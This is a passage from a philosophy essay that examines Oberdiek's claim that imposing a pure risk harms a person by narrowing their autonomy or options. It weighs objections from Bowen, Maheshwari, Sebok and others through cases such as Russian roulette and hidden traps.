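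Oberdiek replies that this rules out only material harm, the kind that tort law compensates. That is a fair point about the law, because the judges in *Hotson* were deciding who should pay for a damaged hip and had no reason to consider the boy's autonomy. But Perry's argument is about what a risk is. If a risk is only a gap in our knowledge, it can't set back a nonmaterial interest any more than a material one. Oberdiek changes what Adam is supposed to have lost but doesn't explain what caused the loss.

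Parr and Slavny generalize the worry in their "Determinism Objection". Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. In a deterministic world, no pure risk was ever going to cause harm, and Parr and Slavny argue that neither the autonomy account nor the harm account can explain why imposing one is wrong. Oberdiek's exception for truly random processes helps only if such processes exist and affect the risks in question. A gun that fired when a radioactive atom decayed might qualify, but it is unclear whether a drunk driver's swerve does.

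In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (2024), a reply to Rowe, Stefánsson tries to save the idea that risks can be harms without assuming any randomness. He accepts Rowe's argument against subjective risk and agrees that defining risk by frequencies does no better in a deterministic world. He suggests understanding objective probability as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed about the relevant facts as possible. The facts then fix the probability, as they fix the temperature. A high temperature can make it unsafe to go for a run even if the runner hasn't noticed it, and Stefánsson thinks a risk can interfere with someone's interests similarly.

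On this view, Beth harms Adam as soon as she starts the lottery machine, if doing so makes it objectively possible for ball 13 to come out. The perfect predictor is not a counterexample, because if anyone could know for certain that ball 13 won't come out, the probability on the best possible judgment is zero and Adam was never at risk.

This answers Rowe, but it may do so by leaving very few pure risks. If perfect prediction is always possible, the probability of a harm that never happens is always zero, so the claim that pure risks can be harms is true but never applies. Stefánsson says that his conclusion holds whether or not the world is deterministic. In a deterministic world, though, it applies to someone only if there are limits on what even an ideal reasoner could know. There may be such limits, but then the size of Adam's loss depends on where they lie, which seems odd.

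### Dangers that full knowledge doesn't remove

Oberdiek can give a better answer, because his account also covers options that a person never takes. A guarantee that the explosives in the wired house would never go off did not make it safe to drill into the wall, and a perfect prediction that no one will be hurt doesn't make every option safe either. Suppose Beth wires her gun to fire if anyone sits on a second, empty bench. The predictor can promise that Adam will stay where he is and the gun won't fire, but the second bench is still closed to him. Rowe's guardian would pay nothing to prevent an injury that isn't coming, but she might pay something to give Adam back the second bench. Oberdiek and his critics disagree about whether she should, so the predictor can't settle their dispute.

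Stefánsson's own main example has this structure. A woman has a heart condition that could be fatal under enough stress, but she never experiences that much stress and never learns of the condition. An ideal reasoner who could foresee her whole life would put her chance of a fatal heart attack at zero. Even so, she could not safely have run a marathon. For the same reason, Adam could not safely have stepped off the curb as Beth drove past.

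This answer works only for options that the person did not take. In a pure risk, the target took some option and came to no harm, so given full knowledge, that option was safe. In a variant of the case, Beth's revolver holds a live round, but the hammer falls on an empty chamber and Adam, who stays on the bench, is unharmed. He could also have safely moved to the grass or gone home. So if only hazards that would really have injured him count, Beth closed none of his options. That result is much worse for Oberdiek than the one with the blank, because playing Russian roulette with a stranger is about as clear a case of a wrongful pure risk as there is.

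He could avoid it by saying that an option is unsafe if taking it could *easily* have led to harm, even though it didn't. The predictor can know that the chamber was empty and also that Adam would have died had the cylinder been one place further round. On this view the danger is in the gun, as Rowe wanted, and it exists even in a deterministic world. The view also distinguishes the live round from the blank, at least if all of Beth's cartridges were blanks. If she happened to pick the only blank from a box of fifty, Adam could easily have died in that case too.

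It is hard to say what counts as "easily". With a revolver the answer seems obvious, because a small turn moves the cylinder from one of its six chambers to the next. With a drunk driver we might imagine a slightly later swerve, a slightly narrower street or one more drink, and how close Adam came to dying depends on which of these we change and by how much. The mine owner had the same problem with frequencies, which were unusable because there were three correct figures and no way to pick one. Oberdiek could again ask a reasonable person to choose, but then whether the sidewalk was open to Adam would again depend partly on somebody's judgment.

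## From fewer safe options to less autonomy

Suppose Oberdiek can say exactly when an option stops being safe, and that Beth closed at least one of Adam's options by making it unsafe to step off the curb as she passed. It doesn't follow that Adam was less autonomous. He could still go to work, phone his brother or cross the road ten seconds later. To connect the lost option with lost autonomy, Oberdiek relies on Raz's account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

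### The pit and the island

Raz described an autonomous person as part-author of their own life. In his view, this requires the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

Raz used two invented cases to explain what an adequate range of options must include. In one, a man falls into a pit and lives there for the rest of his life. He has enough food and is not in pain, but he can barely move, and he only decides things like whether to eat now or later. In the other, a woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, and she never gets to think about anything else. Raz thought neither was autonomous, because the man makes only trivial choices and the woman makes only choices that could kill her. An adequate range must therefore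 include both small and large decisions, and a person's survival can't depend on most of them. The options must also differ from one another. Someone choosing among a hundred identical houses has less choice than someone deciding between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

Raz never said exactly how much is enough. In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall quotes him calling this "an enormously difficult problem" and reports his suggested general test. Over a lifetime, a person's options should let them use the capacities that people have an innate drive to use, such as moving around, engaging the imagination and feeling affection, and should also let them leave any of these undeveloped. Wall objects that this test is too easy to pass. The Old Order Amish, a traditional religious community, give their members ways to do everything on Raz's list, yet Wall takes it as obvious that their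 way of life does not support autonomy.

A pure risk does nothing to its target's mental abilities, so if it violates any of Raz's conditions, the condition must be independence or range. Although a risk, like coercion, is something one person does to another, a coercer wants to direct someone's choices. Beth wasn't trying to get Adam to do anything, and a danger he never notices can't direct his choices. If pure risks did work like coercion, Oberdiek wouldn't need to count options, because Raz held that coercion can invade someone's autonomy while leaving them plenty of options. A slave with an indulgent master might have more to choose from than a poor free man and still not be living his own life.

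*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a chapter on the relevant part of Raz's book, might offer a way around this. It presents his account as deeply relational, which means roughly that a person's autonomy depends on how other people stand toward them. Someone could use this to argue that Adam was at Beth's mercy for a few seconds. That may well be true, but it would be a complaint about Beth's power over Adam, and it would be just as strong if she had closed none of his options.

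Oberdiek relies on the remaining condition, range. In *Imposing Risk* he writes that "one is autonomous when one can plot and pursue one's own worthwhile path", and that this requires a range of valuable options.

The island is the more useful of Raz's two cases for Oberdiek, because the woman is confined by danger. She could physically build a house or lie on the beach, but the animal would kill her if she did. She knows about the animal, though, and much of what is wrong with her life comes from the constant effort of escaping it. Suppose instead that she never finds out. The animal stalks her for thirty years, and by luck she is always out of reach when it strikes. She builds the house and plants a garden, but on almost any day a different plan would have got her killed. Her life looks like that of an autonomous person. But if her range of options is what she could really have done, it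 was about as narrow as that of the woman who knew. This is the best case for saying that a pure risk can reduce autonomy on Raz's own terms. However, the danger covers the whole island and lasts for thirty years, whereas Beth was gone in seconds.

### Losing one option among many

Raz accepted that one life can be more autonomous than another, but he stated the requirement about options as a threshold. A person needs enough good and varied options. Adam has far more than enough, as do most people on whom a driver, a factory or a careless builder imposes a risk. They can lose an option and still have an adequate range, in which case the risk has not done the damage that the autonomy account attributes to it. Bowen reports in a note that Ben Colburn made this point to him.

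Oberdiek avoids this by departing from Raz and treating autonomy as something that comes in degrees, so that losing even one option can reduce it. Bowen suggests the same revision for anyone who wants to answer Colburn. Oberdiek can support it by pointing out that laying enough traps around Adam would eventually destroy his autonomy, which suggests that each trap reduces it.

The inference from fewer safe options to less autonomy isn't reliable. Suppose a bridge hangs from a hundred cables but needs only sixty. If someone cuts all of them, it falls, but after they cut the first one, people can cross exactly as before. The missing cable leaves the bridge with less to spare, and Oberdiek could say that a trap likewise leaves a person nearer to losing their autonomy. But being nearer to a loss is only a risk of loss, and the account is supposed to explain why risks matter.

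Each reply to Colburn creates a problem for Oberdiek. If he keeps Raz's threshold, he can rely on Raz's cases, but he can explain only dangers as extensive as the animal on the island, so Beth's drive would reduce nobody's autonomy. If he treats autonomy as a matter of degree, he can include Beth, but the pit and the island no longer give him much support. They show that people need enough options, which could be true even if the thousandth option adds nothing. He would also have to say that a driver who takes the last parking space reduces the autonomy of whoever arrives next. He might accept this and add that parking is easy to justify, but he would then have found nothing distinctive about imposing a risk.

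A more sensible version of the degree view would give options more weight the more valuable they are and the more variety they add. Closing the only path to the sea would then matter more than closing one of ten. But an option's weight has little to do with the gravity of the risk. Suppose a park keeper carelessly leaves an electric fence on all summer, so that anyone who enters the park gets a painful but harmless shock. Adam is busy, doesn't go there that summer, and never hears about the fence. He has lost a pleasant option for three months, whereas Beth deprived him, for a few seconds, of the option of stepping in front of a car, which he had no wish to do. The keeper took much more from his range of options, but almost everyone would say Beth treated him worse. Oberdiek could count an option as more thoroughly closed when the threatened harm is death, but then the threat of death, rather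 than the loss of the option, would explain almost all of why Beth's treatment of Adam was worse.

Wall rejects the idea that more options always mean more autonomy, partly because people use their autonomy to close options, as when they marry, and partly because some options tempt people away from the lives they want. But he also thinks it is a mistake to care only about whether people have an adequate range of options. Suppose that Henry has enough options and we could give him another that would really interest him. Wall argues that if we care about Henry's autonomy, we have a reason to give him that option. This supports Oberdiek's claim that options can matter beyond an adequate range, but only for options that mean something to the person.

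Wall also describes "vital options", which someone needs to continue the life they have already chosen. A man who has organized his life around a family farm may no longer have an adequate range of options if the farm becomes impossible to run, even though he could take many other jobs. The same might be true of some pure risks. If a factory secretly contaminates a lake, it affects a woman who has trained for years to swim across it much more than her neighbor, who can't stand cold water. This would be true even if she broke her leg the week before the swim and never entered the lake. The argument works well for her but not for Adam, because stepping off that curb was not vital to anything he had planned.

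Accounts differ on whether autonomy belongs to a life or to a single choice. Raz's conditions are mainly conditions on an autonomous life, and Wall says explicitly that people realize autonomy over a lifetime or a substantial stretch of one. A few seconds of danger make almost no difference on that scale. When Bowen sets out the autonomy account, he instead says that a person's *choice* is autonomous only if they have an adequate range of valuable options. Small losses look much larger on this version, since a single choice may involve only two options.

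### An open future

Oberdiek also writes that "narrowing one's open future diminishes one's autonomy". The idea of an open future comes from Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). Feinberg noticed that adults can violate some of a child's rights long before the child can use them. A baby can't walk, but someone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to walk down the street. Parents can do something similar by giving a child so little education that only one kind of life will be possible later. Feinberg thought that adults should hold these options in trust for the child, and that a good upbringing should leave as many open as possible.

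This suits Oberdiek in two ways. The child loses options at once, without noticing and before trying to use them, and Feinberg's ideal is closer to having as many as possible than to having enough. But the losses that concerned Feinberg are lasting ones, such as growing up without legs or without schooling. Once Beth has driven past, Adam can do everything he could have done if she had stayed at home, except what he might have done in those few seconds. A lasting danger, such as a contaminated lake, narrows a person's future much more clearly than a passing one.

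Bowen makes a related point by extending his case of the two doors. Door A now leads to a choice between A1 and A2, and door B to a choice between B1 and B2. Door B is again locked, and Chooser goes through door A. Bowen holds that her choice between A1 and A2 is autonomous, whatever we think about her choice of door, because otherwise one non-autonomous choice would make every later choice non-autonomous. Chooser can no longer have B1 or B2, but she gave those up by choosing A, as she would have if door B had been unlocked.

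### Does the menu matter if the choice is the same?

Many philosophers think that whether a decision is autonomous depends on how the person arrived at it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, for example, a central question is which influences on a decision undermine a person's authority over what they do. This is a problem for Oberdiek because a pure risk, like the one Beth imposed on Adam, doesn't influence any of its target's decisions.

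The case for ignoring a person's range of options often begins with examples like those the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. A scientist secretly implants a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote for a certain candidate if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones votes for that candidate for his own reasons, and the device never does anything. He couldn't have done otherwise, but it seems wrong to excuse him for that reason, since the device played no part in what he did. Frankfurt was writing about moral responsibility, but Bowen notes that such cases also challenge the idea that autonomy requires a range of options. The challenge is strongest for single acts. If the device stood ready to control everything Jones did for fifty years, he might be responsible for each act and still, in Raz's sense, have had very little say over the shape of his life.

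Bowen builds a rival to Raz's account from the work of the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti. Olsaretti says that a choice is not voluntary if the person made it *because* they had no other acceptable alternative. She treats autonomy as a further capacity to reflect on one's desires and decide which of them to act on. Bowen combines these ideas into the view that a choice is autonomous if the person didn't make it for lack of acceptable alternatives and if it fits what they want on reflection. Chooser's choice meets both conditions. She took door A because she liked what was behind it, and the lock on door B can't have been her reason because she didn't know about it. On Oberdiek's view, her choice was not autonomous, or at least was less so, because she could open only door A.

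Locke describes a man who is happy to stay in a room without knowing it is locked, and concludes that he stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Simons, in his Jotwell review, thinks the case shows an important sense in which a contented person may lack a genuine choice. But Olsaretti could accept both of Locke's conclusions, because her account concerns whether a choice is voluntary, and she can grant that the man has lost some liberty without knowing it. The example supports Oberdiek only if losing that liberty also makes someone less autonomous, which Locke's conclusions do not address.

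Wall has a better argument for Oberdiek's side. Suppose that you consider several options carefully and pick one, then discover that it was the only one you had. Wall thinks you would judge that your choice had lacked something significant, even though you got what you chose, because autonomy depends partly on what you could have done if you had decided differently. In a note he cites Thomas Hurka, who argues that someone who chooses both realizes one option and blocks the others. Chooser thinks she blocked door B, but Locker had already blocked it, so part of what she took to be her own doing was his.

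That seems right about Chooser, and it gives Oberdiek a reason to insist that the menu of options matters. It helps him less with Adam. Chooser considered door B and rejected it, but Adam never thought about stepping into the road, so Beth did not settle a question that he believed he was settling. Most of the options that pure risks close are like this, since people do not usually think about whether to lean on a particular railing or drink from a particular tap.

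Bowen leaves open whether autonomy requires a range of options. He says only that an explanation of why risk is harmful is less attractive if it depends on such a disputed claim. This objection is fairly mild, because any explanation of what is wrong with pure risk will probably depend on something other philosophers dispute. But a reader who thinks autonomy depends only on how people decide has no reason to follow Oberdiek beyond this step.

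### If the loss is one of freedom

Oberdiek might do better to say that Beth took some of Adam's freedom. Maria Ferretti (2016), in *Risk Imposition and Freedom*, argues that a risk reduces a person's overall freedom, meaning their freedom across everything they could do. As Bowen reports her view, the moral problem with imposing a risk is that it fails to respect people as moral agents, because it reduces their freedom.

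One way to measure overall freedom is to count the combinations of actions open to a person. Suppose Adam has three decisions to make this evening, with four options in each, which gives him 64 possible evenings. Then someone hides a deadly trap on one of the four routes he could take in the first decision. He can still take that route, but he has lost the 16 evenings that begin with it, so 48 remain. This explains how a trap can reduce his freedom even though he can still physically step on it. A slight danger can also reduce his freedom slightly. If the route instead carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, we could say that he has lost a thousandth of those 16 evenings, much as the graded reading of a closed option would suggest.

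Colburn's point no longer matters on this account, because a person with 48 evenings has less freedom than a person with 64, whether or not 48 is plenty. Locke's man is no longer a difficulty either, since everyone agrees that he was not at liberty to leave. Olsaretti gives a similar example, in which a woman lives in a city surrounded by an electrified fence but has no wish to leave, because the city has everything she could want. She stays voluntarily although she isn't free to go.

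Which account we adopt also affects which dangers count. Raz's man in the pit would have had just as few options if he had fallen in by accident as if someone had pushed him. Wall thinks the cause generally doesn't matter to autonomy either. He allows that an unjust interference can make a person's options worse than a natural obstacle would, because it affects their relations with others, but he adds that the extra loss is quite small when the interference is a one-off act by a stranger. So it hardly matters to Adam's autonomy whether Beth or a falling branch made the curb dangerous. On many theories of freedom, only obstacles for which other people are responsible make someone unfree. If Ferretti's account adopts such a theory, it can treat imposed risks differently from natural hazards, as Oberdiek also wants to do.

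The disadvantage is that many losses of freedom don't seem to matter. A dozen of Adam's 16 lost evenings may have been ones nobody would want. Raz counted only worthwhile options because he valued freedom for the sake of autonomy. The abstract of his chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986) describes autonomy as underlying both negative freedom (roughly, the absence of interference) and positive freedom (roughly, the ability to direct one's own life). Anyone who agrees with Raz will think Adam has little to complain about if someone takes a little of his freedom but leaves his autonomy intact.

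Ferretti can answer that respecting people as moral agents includes respecting what they are free to do, even when it is worth little to them. But this brings her closer to Kumar, who thinks someone can be wronged without ending up worse off, than to Griffin, who requires every wrong to make a difference to somebody's life. Oberdiek wanted to satisfy both Kumar and Griffin. If he based his account on freedom instead of autonomy, he would have to show that Adam's life went worse because he lacked an option he was never going to take, and that is harder to believe about a loss of freedom than about a loss of autonomy.

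## Whether the lost autonomy is a harm, a wrong or neither

Even if Beth reduced Adam's autonomy a little when she drove past, Oberdiek still has to show that this left Adam worse off, because he defines a harm as a setback to somebody's interests. The usual test is whether a person is worse off than they would have been otherwise. If Beth had taken a taxi, Adam would have walked home along the same sidewalk and had the same evening, so by that test she doesn't seem to have harmed him.

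### What Adam would have done and what he could have done

Oberdiek judges harm by the position the victim *could* have been in, whereas the usual test uses the position they *would* have been in. If Beth had not been on the road, Adam could have stepped off the curb safely, though he wouldn't have. Oberdiek concludes that a person can live the life they would have lived anyway and still be harmed, because someone has closed off other lives they might have led.

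This change is smaller than it sounds, because we still compare the evening with Beth in it to the evening without her and only add to the list of things that can make one evening better for Adam than the other. If the list covers only what happens to him, the two evenings are the same. If it also covers what he could safely have done, they differ slightly. Bowen sets up the autonomy account this way, keeping the usual test and supposing that autonomy is part of well-being. Perry prefers a test that compares a person's position with their own earlier position, but it raises the same problem for Oberdiek, because Adam was no worse off after Beth appeared than before unless we count the curb.

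Not everyone will count the lost autonomy as a harm. Bowen points out that someone who thinks well-being consists only of pleasure will say that a loss of autonomy harms a person only if it reduces their pleasure, which a pure risk never does. Other people may be unsure whether it is a harm. Suppose two retired teachers spend thirty years in the same village because they like it there. Throughout that time the government has secretly barred one of them from leaving the country, but she never tries to leave and never finds out. Most people would say the government wronged her, but I suspect far fewer would say her retirement went worse than the other teacher's.

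Oberdiek accounts for the loss by widening the idea of a life. A person has a biological life, which is the life of their body, and an experiential life, which is how things seem and feel to them. A pure risk affects neither. But Oberdiek thinks people also have a "normative life" (quoted in Sebok's Jotwell review), which consists roughly of what they have reason to do and which options are acceptable for them to take. It can change without their knowledge. If a woman's aunt dies and leaves her a house, she has a new option before the lawyer's letter arrives, though she feels no different and her health is unchanged.

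Oberdiek draws on Nagel and Feinberg here. Nagel held that things outside a person's body and mind can happen to them. He also described an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, but he has suffered a terrible misfortune, which we can see only by comparing his life with the one he could have had. Feinberg thought that a person's good extends beyond their experience and can outlast their biological life, so ruining a dead woman's reputation might harm her.

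These examples support Oberdiek's claim that a harm need not hurt. They give weaker support to the claim that a person can be harmed when their life goes just as it would have gone anyway. Nagel's injured man would have led a completely different life without the injury, and the dead woman would otherwise have kept her good name. In both cases something the person had reason to care about turned out badly, but nothing turned out badly for Adam.

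### Options that come back

Sebok raises another difficulty. While you are eating dinner, someone points a revolver at you and pulls the trigger. You don't know they are there. One of the revolver's six chambers holds a bullet, but the gun doesn't fire. Sebok is willing to say that the shooter raised the chance that your plans, such as finishing dinner and staying alive, would fail. But the plans didn't fail, and he asks how the shooter altered your autonomy once the danger had passed. "Your options return to where they were," he writes.

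The natural answer is that a past loss is still a loss. A prisoner released after a week has still lost that week. Likewise, if the shooter closed one of your options for a second, you lacked it for that second, whatever happened later.

This answer works only if what you lost was an option. If you lost only a better chance of finishing your dinner, and you then finished it, it is hard to find a time when you were missing something. Sebok's two ways of describing the case therefore lead to different results, and Oberdiek needs the one in which an option closes.

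Even then, the answer shows only that there was a loss, which may have been tiny. If the town library closes for an hour while you are at work, you can't borrow a book during that hour. Reopening the library doesn't change that, but you would hardly call the closure a setback. If it closed for five years, you might reasonably feel that you had lost something, even if you seldom went. Whether a closure is a setback therefore depends heavily on its length, and some of the gravest pure risks last only about as long as it takes to pull a trigger.

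Sebok is still sympathetic to Oberdiek's project. He notes that a slowly growing number of jurisdictions let patients sue for the "loss of a chance" when a doctor's carelessness lowers their odds of recovery, and he takes this as a sign that Oberdiek's intuition has deep roots. But the patients in these cases have usually died or been left disabled, and the court uses the lost chance to decide how much of that outcome the doctor should pay for. A patient who recovered fully despite her doctor's carelessness would be a better parallel to Adam, and she would normally have no claim.

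### When the risk comes true

If a risk harms people in its own right, it should also harm those who go on to suffer the injury. Bowen bases an objection on this, which he calls the Magnitude of Harm Problem. Suppose someone exposes one victim to a 0.5 chance of electrocution and another to a 0.25 chance. Bowen sets the harm of electrocution at 100 and, as a crude measure, multiplies it by the probability to get the harm of the risk, which is 50 for the first victim and 25 for the second. If neither gets a shock, this is a sensible result for anyone who thinks that risks are harms. But if both are electrocuted, their total harms are 150 and 125, even though their injuries are identical.

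Bowen finds it implausible that the first victim has suffered more harm overall. If compensation should match the harm, that victim would also be entitled to more. This seems even odder when nobody is responsible. If lightning strikes two hikers and burns them equally, we don't think the one standing in the more dangerous place was harmed more. On the same arithmetic, someone who suffers an injury of 80 after a 0.5 risk is harmed as much as someone who suffers an injury of 100 after a 0.2 risk, since 80 + 40 and 100 + 20 both equal 120.

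Finkelstein, who thinks that risks harm people by frustrating their preferences, replies that when the injury happens, it absorbs the harm of the risk, so each victim's total harm is 100. Bowen answers that it is hard to see why a risk should do damage of its own only when no injury follows. He also shows that absorption moves the problem to the electrocution itself, which now harms the two victims by different amounts. The first victim has already lost 50 when the current reaches her, so it makes her only 50 worse off, while the second has lost 25, so it makes him 75 worse off.

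| | First victim (0.5 risk) | Second victim (0.25 risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of the risk alone | 50 | 25 |
| Total after the injury, simply adding | 150 | 125 |
| Total after the injury, with absorption | 100 | 100 |
| What the injury itself adds, with absorption | 50 | 75 |

Bowen considers the reply that each electrocution is still a harm of 100, whatever difference it makes to the victim's running total. Similarly, if one gunman shoots a man whom a second gunman was about to shoot, we say the first has done him a great harm, even though the man would have died anyway. But Bowen thinks defenders of this reply would have to explain why a risk should preempt part of a later injury in the same way, and he doubts that they can.

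Oberdiek could reply that none of this applies to him, because lost autonomy and a burn are different kinds of thing and can't be added together. This reply doesn't help him much, because we don't need a common scale to compare two people with the same burn when one of them has also lost more autonomy. Other things being equal, that person has suffered more harm overall.

He would do better to question the figures of 50 and 25. Multiplying the injury by its probability is a natural way to measure a risk that frustrates a preference, but the loss of an option need not be measured that way. On the threshold reading, both risks are probably high enough to close the option, and then both victims have lost the same thing. If we value the lost option at 2, each has a total of 102. If one victim's risk fell below the threshold, the totals would differ by 2, which is easier to accept. Suppose two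 walkers break a leg in identical pits, and someone had also laid traps on every other path one of them could have taken. It doesn't seem absurd to say that this walker was slightly worse off, because he never had a safe way home.

Oberdiek can therefore manage Bowen's problem as long as the loss of autonomy is small. But he also wants this loss to explain why playing Russian roulette with someone who survives is so serious. A loss of 2 looks much too small to explain that, and if he raises it to 50, he has to accept Bowen's totals.

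### Maheshwari's objections

In *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021), Kritika Maheshwari criticizes the view that pure risks are wrong because they are harmful. She distinguishes two versions of it. On the first, being at risk itself makes a person worse off, either because it frustrates their preferences, as Finkelstein thinks, or because it reduces their autonomy, as Oberdiek thinks. On the second, risks harm people through their effects, such as fear. Maheshwari rejects both forms of the first version. She accepts the second only for a narrow range of cases, so she concludes that harm can't be the general explanation of what is wrong with imposing pure risks.

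Her distinction helps sort the ways risks limit people. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, imagines an area where anyone who walks there has a 59% chance of injury, and some people stay away because they think the risk is too great. Their loss, like fear, is an effect of the risk, so it supports only the second form of the view, and Oberdiek needs the first.

Maheshwari also raises the reference class problem against Finkelstein, using a case that is a problem for Oberdiek too. A careless pilot flies a defective plane. Half of the people who fly in planes like this one die, and a passenger would prefer not to face a 50% risk of dying. But she is also one of the people flying on a Thursday, and only 5% of them die. If we describe her risk as 50%, the pilot has frustrated her preference, and if we describe it as 5%, he hasn't. The same flight would then both harm her and not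 harm her. Ordinary harms, such as the pain of being stabbed in the leg, don't depend on how anyone describes what was done.

If probability decides when an option is closed, the passenger's autonomy also depends on how the risk is described. With a 10% threshold, flying on this plane is closed to her on the first description and open on the second. Oberdiek's rule about the gravest characterization selects the 50% figure, but, as with the mine owner, the rule determines what the pilot has to justify, not how well the passenger's life is going.

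In a later article, *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, Maheshwari (2024) offers another explanation of the wrong. She calls accounts like Oberdiek's "isolationist", a name she credits to him, because they explain what is wrong with risking something in isolation from what is wrong with doing it. In her view, purely risking killing someone is wrong because killing people is wrong. She adds that the worse it would be to do something, the worse it generally is to risk doing it, which we would expect if the two wrongs were connected.

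This is close to the view of Parr and Slavny, who say that risking an act is wrong because doing so makes it more likely that the features that would make the act wrong will be present. Maheshwari thinks this view fails when one of those features is an intention. Suppose that part of what makes it wrong to kill someone is the killer's intention to kill. Bill plays Russian roulette with his sleeping friend Joe for fun. He doesn't intend to kill Joe, and pulling the trigger doesn't make him any more likely to form that intention. If he did have it, it would already be a fact about him, and we wouldn't need to talk about its probability. She therefore appeals to the general fact that killing is wrong instead of the likelihood of each feature that makes it wrong.

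Maheshwari doesn't think this refutes Oberdiek. She allows that Bill might act wrongly both because killing is wrong and because he reduces Joe's options, and she thinks a complete theory would often include both kinds of explanation. Oberdiek could accept this, but it would give his account a smaller role. He wrote that the moral significance of pure risking lies in the narrowing of a person's future. If Maheshwari is right, that narrowing is at most a further reason against an act we already had strong reason to condemn.

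### Taking someone's life into your hands

Oberdiek also suggests that someone who imposes a risk claims authority over options that belong to another person. This explanation may not need a harm. Whether Adam could safely step off the curb depended on how Beth chose to get home, and she acted as though she were entitled to decide whether he could. People describe reckless drivers as taking other people's lives into their hands, even when the drivers hit no one.

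A wrong of this sort doesn't seem to require any loss. Suppose your neighbor takes your rowing boat out at night without asking, when you would never have used it, and returns it exactly as he found it. He has still treated your boat as if it were his. The law recognizes wrongs like this through nominal damages, a token sum for someone whose rights were violated without any loss that a court can measure. Sebok notes that courts sometimes add a larger sum, and says that this practice needs a justification. It is easier to justify if the defendant committed a wrong separate from any loss.

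On this version of the account, several earlier objections lose their force. Beth wronged Adam by taking charge of his options, so it doesn't matter that they came back. Bowen's sums don't arise either, since the two victims of electrocution have suffered the same harm and differ only in how badly someone treated them. Bowen says his argument leaves room for this. The gun with a blank in it, which Rowe used to show that a risk may not interfere with anything, is no longer a problem, because Beth acted as if Adam's life were hers to gamble with, even though she closed none of his options by pulling the trigger.

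Someone might object that this is still a harm. Feinberg thought that nearly all wrongs are harms to some extent. In an example Placani takes from him, someone breaks a promise, and by luck the person they promised ends up better off. Feinberg held that the promise-breaker had still set back that person's interest in being able to determine the future for themselves. By the same reasoning, Beth set back an interest of Adam's when she claimed authority over his options. But then she harmed him *by* wronging him, whereas Oberdiek's original argument went from the harm to the need for a justification. A harm that exists only because the act was wrong can't explain why it was wrong.

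It is also odd to say that careless people claim authority over anything. A daydreaming driver hasn't decided that pedestrians' lives are hers to risk, since she hasn't thought about pedestrians, and Oberdiek wants to cover inadvertent risks as well as deliberate ones. He can answer that claiming authority needn't be a conscious act. Someone who absent-mindedly parks across your driveway has taken over your decision about when your car can leave. This seems fair, although the claim of authority then describes what the act does to the other person's control over their affairs, rather than anything the driver thinks or asserts.

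That leaves the harder question of why the decision belonged to Adam. Beth can't wrongly claim authority over his options unless she already had a duty to leave them alone, and that duty is what we were trying to explain. Bowen makes a similar complaint about Placani's rival account, on which someone who aims to harm another person sets back that person's interest in dignity. Bowen thinks imposing a risk is disrespectful only because we already owe it to people not to.

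Oberdiek could still appeal to autonomy, but in a different role. Raz held that a person has a right when one of their interests is reason enough to put others under a duty. The interest can justify the duty even if a particular breach doesn't damage the interest. If a man on a train reads a stranger's diary while she sleeps and forgets it all by the next station, he has probably done nothing to her privacy that matters to her life. Her interest in privacy still explains why he shouldn't have read it. In the same way, people's interest in controlling their own lives could explain why others may not impose risks on them, and Oberdiek wouldn't have to show that every such risk reduces someone's autonomy.

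Bowen also proposes a right against risk that can be violated without harm, but he bases it on well-being in general. He borrows an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who compares a ball at the bottom of a hole with a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither ball falls, but the second could easily have fallen. Bowen suggests that people have a right against others putting their well-being in the second ball's position. If someone plays Russian roulette with you and the gun doesn't fire, you are no worse off, but you could easily have been much worse off. Bowen thinks this is enough to violate your right.

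Bowen's proposal better explains how serious a risk is. Suppose one person plays Russian roulette with Adam using a live round, and another does the same with a water pistol that has a 1 in 6 chance of soaking his shirt. Each takes a decision away from Adam, at the same odds. The first is far worse, and on Bowen's view this is because Adam could easily have died, whereas in the second case he could easily have got wet. Oberdiek can correctly say that the first person claimed authority over Adam's life and the second only over his shirt. But the difference between the two claims depends on how much worse it would be for Adam to die than to get wet, which is part of the obvious explanation Oberdiek wanted to avoid.

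## Cases where the victim's choices make no difference

A hidden trap endangers only the people who walk where it lies, so it is easy to say which option it closes. Other risks threaten a person equally whatever she does, so it is hard to identify any option she has lost. Several of Oberdiek's critics rely on such cases, and some of these involve acts that are among the worst one person can do to another without injuring them.

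### A sleeping housemate and a surgical sponge

In Bowen's main case, Roulette, a woman called Target is asleep when her housemate, Shooter, comes into her room and plays Russian roulette with the gun pointed at her. The gun doesn't fire, and Shooter never plays again. Bowen treats this as a pure risk and asks which valuable option Shooter took from Target.

The answer isn't obvious, since Target was asleep and wasn't choosing anything. Perhaps Shooter made it unsafe to go to sleep that night, and Bowen allows that this might have stopped that one choice from being autonomous. But suppose Shooter would have come in with the gun even if Target had stayed up reading. Then sleeping was no more dangerous than reading, and it would be arbitrary to say that Shooter had closed off one option and not the other.

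Oberdiek could say instead that Shooter threatened all of Target's future choices, because she would have made none of them if the gun had fired. Bowen replies that Shooter only *risked* taking those choices away. He supports this with the longer version of his two-doors example, in which the lock on door B doesn't undermine Chooser's later choice behind door A. The next morning, Target can go to work, call in sick or leave town, and she chooses as freely as if Shooter had never put her at risk.

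Part of Bowen's argument depends on treating autonomy as a feature of single choices. If autonomy belongs to a whole life, it matters less that Target was asleep. She still had a job and a plane ticket for Friday, and it would be strange to say that she had no options until she woke up. So Oberdiek can say that Friday's trip was among the options at stake when Shooter pulled the trigger. But the only effect on the trip was that, for an instant, there was a 1 in 6 chance that Target would never take it, and the same was true of everything else she might have done that week.

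In his Jotwell review, Simons raises a similar problem with two medical cases. In the first, a surgeon operates carelessly on a patient's heart and leaves him much more likely to have a sudden, fatal heart attack. The patient doesn't know this, but he can no longer exercise hard, smoke or eat enormous meals as safely as before, so Oberdiek is right that the patient has lost something. Simons doubts that this loss is what would upset the patient if he learned the truth on his deathbed.

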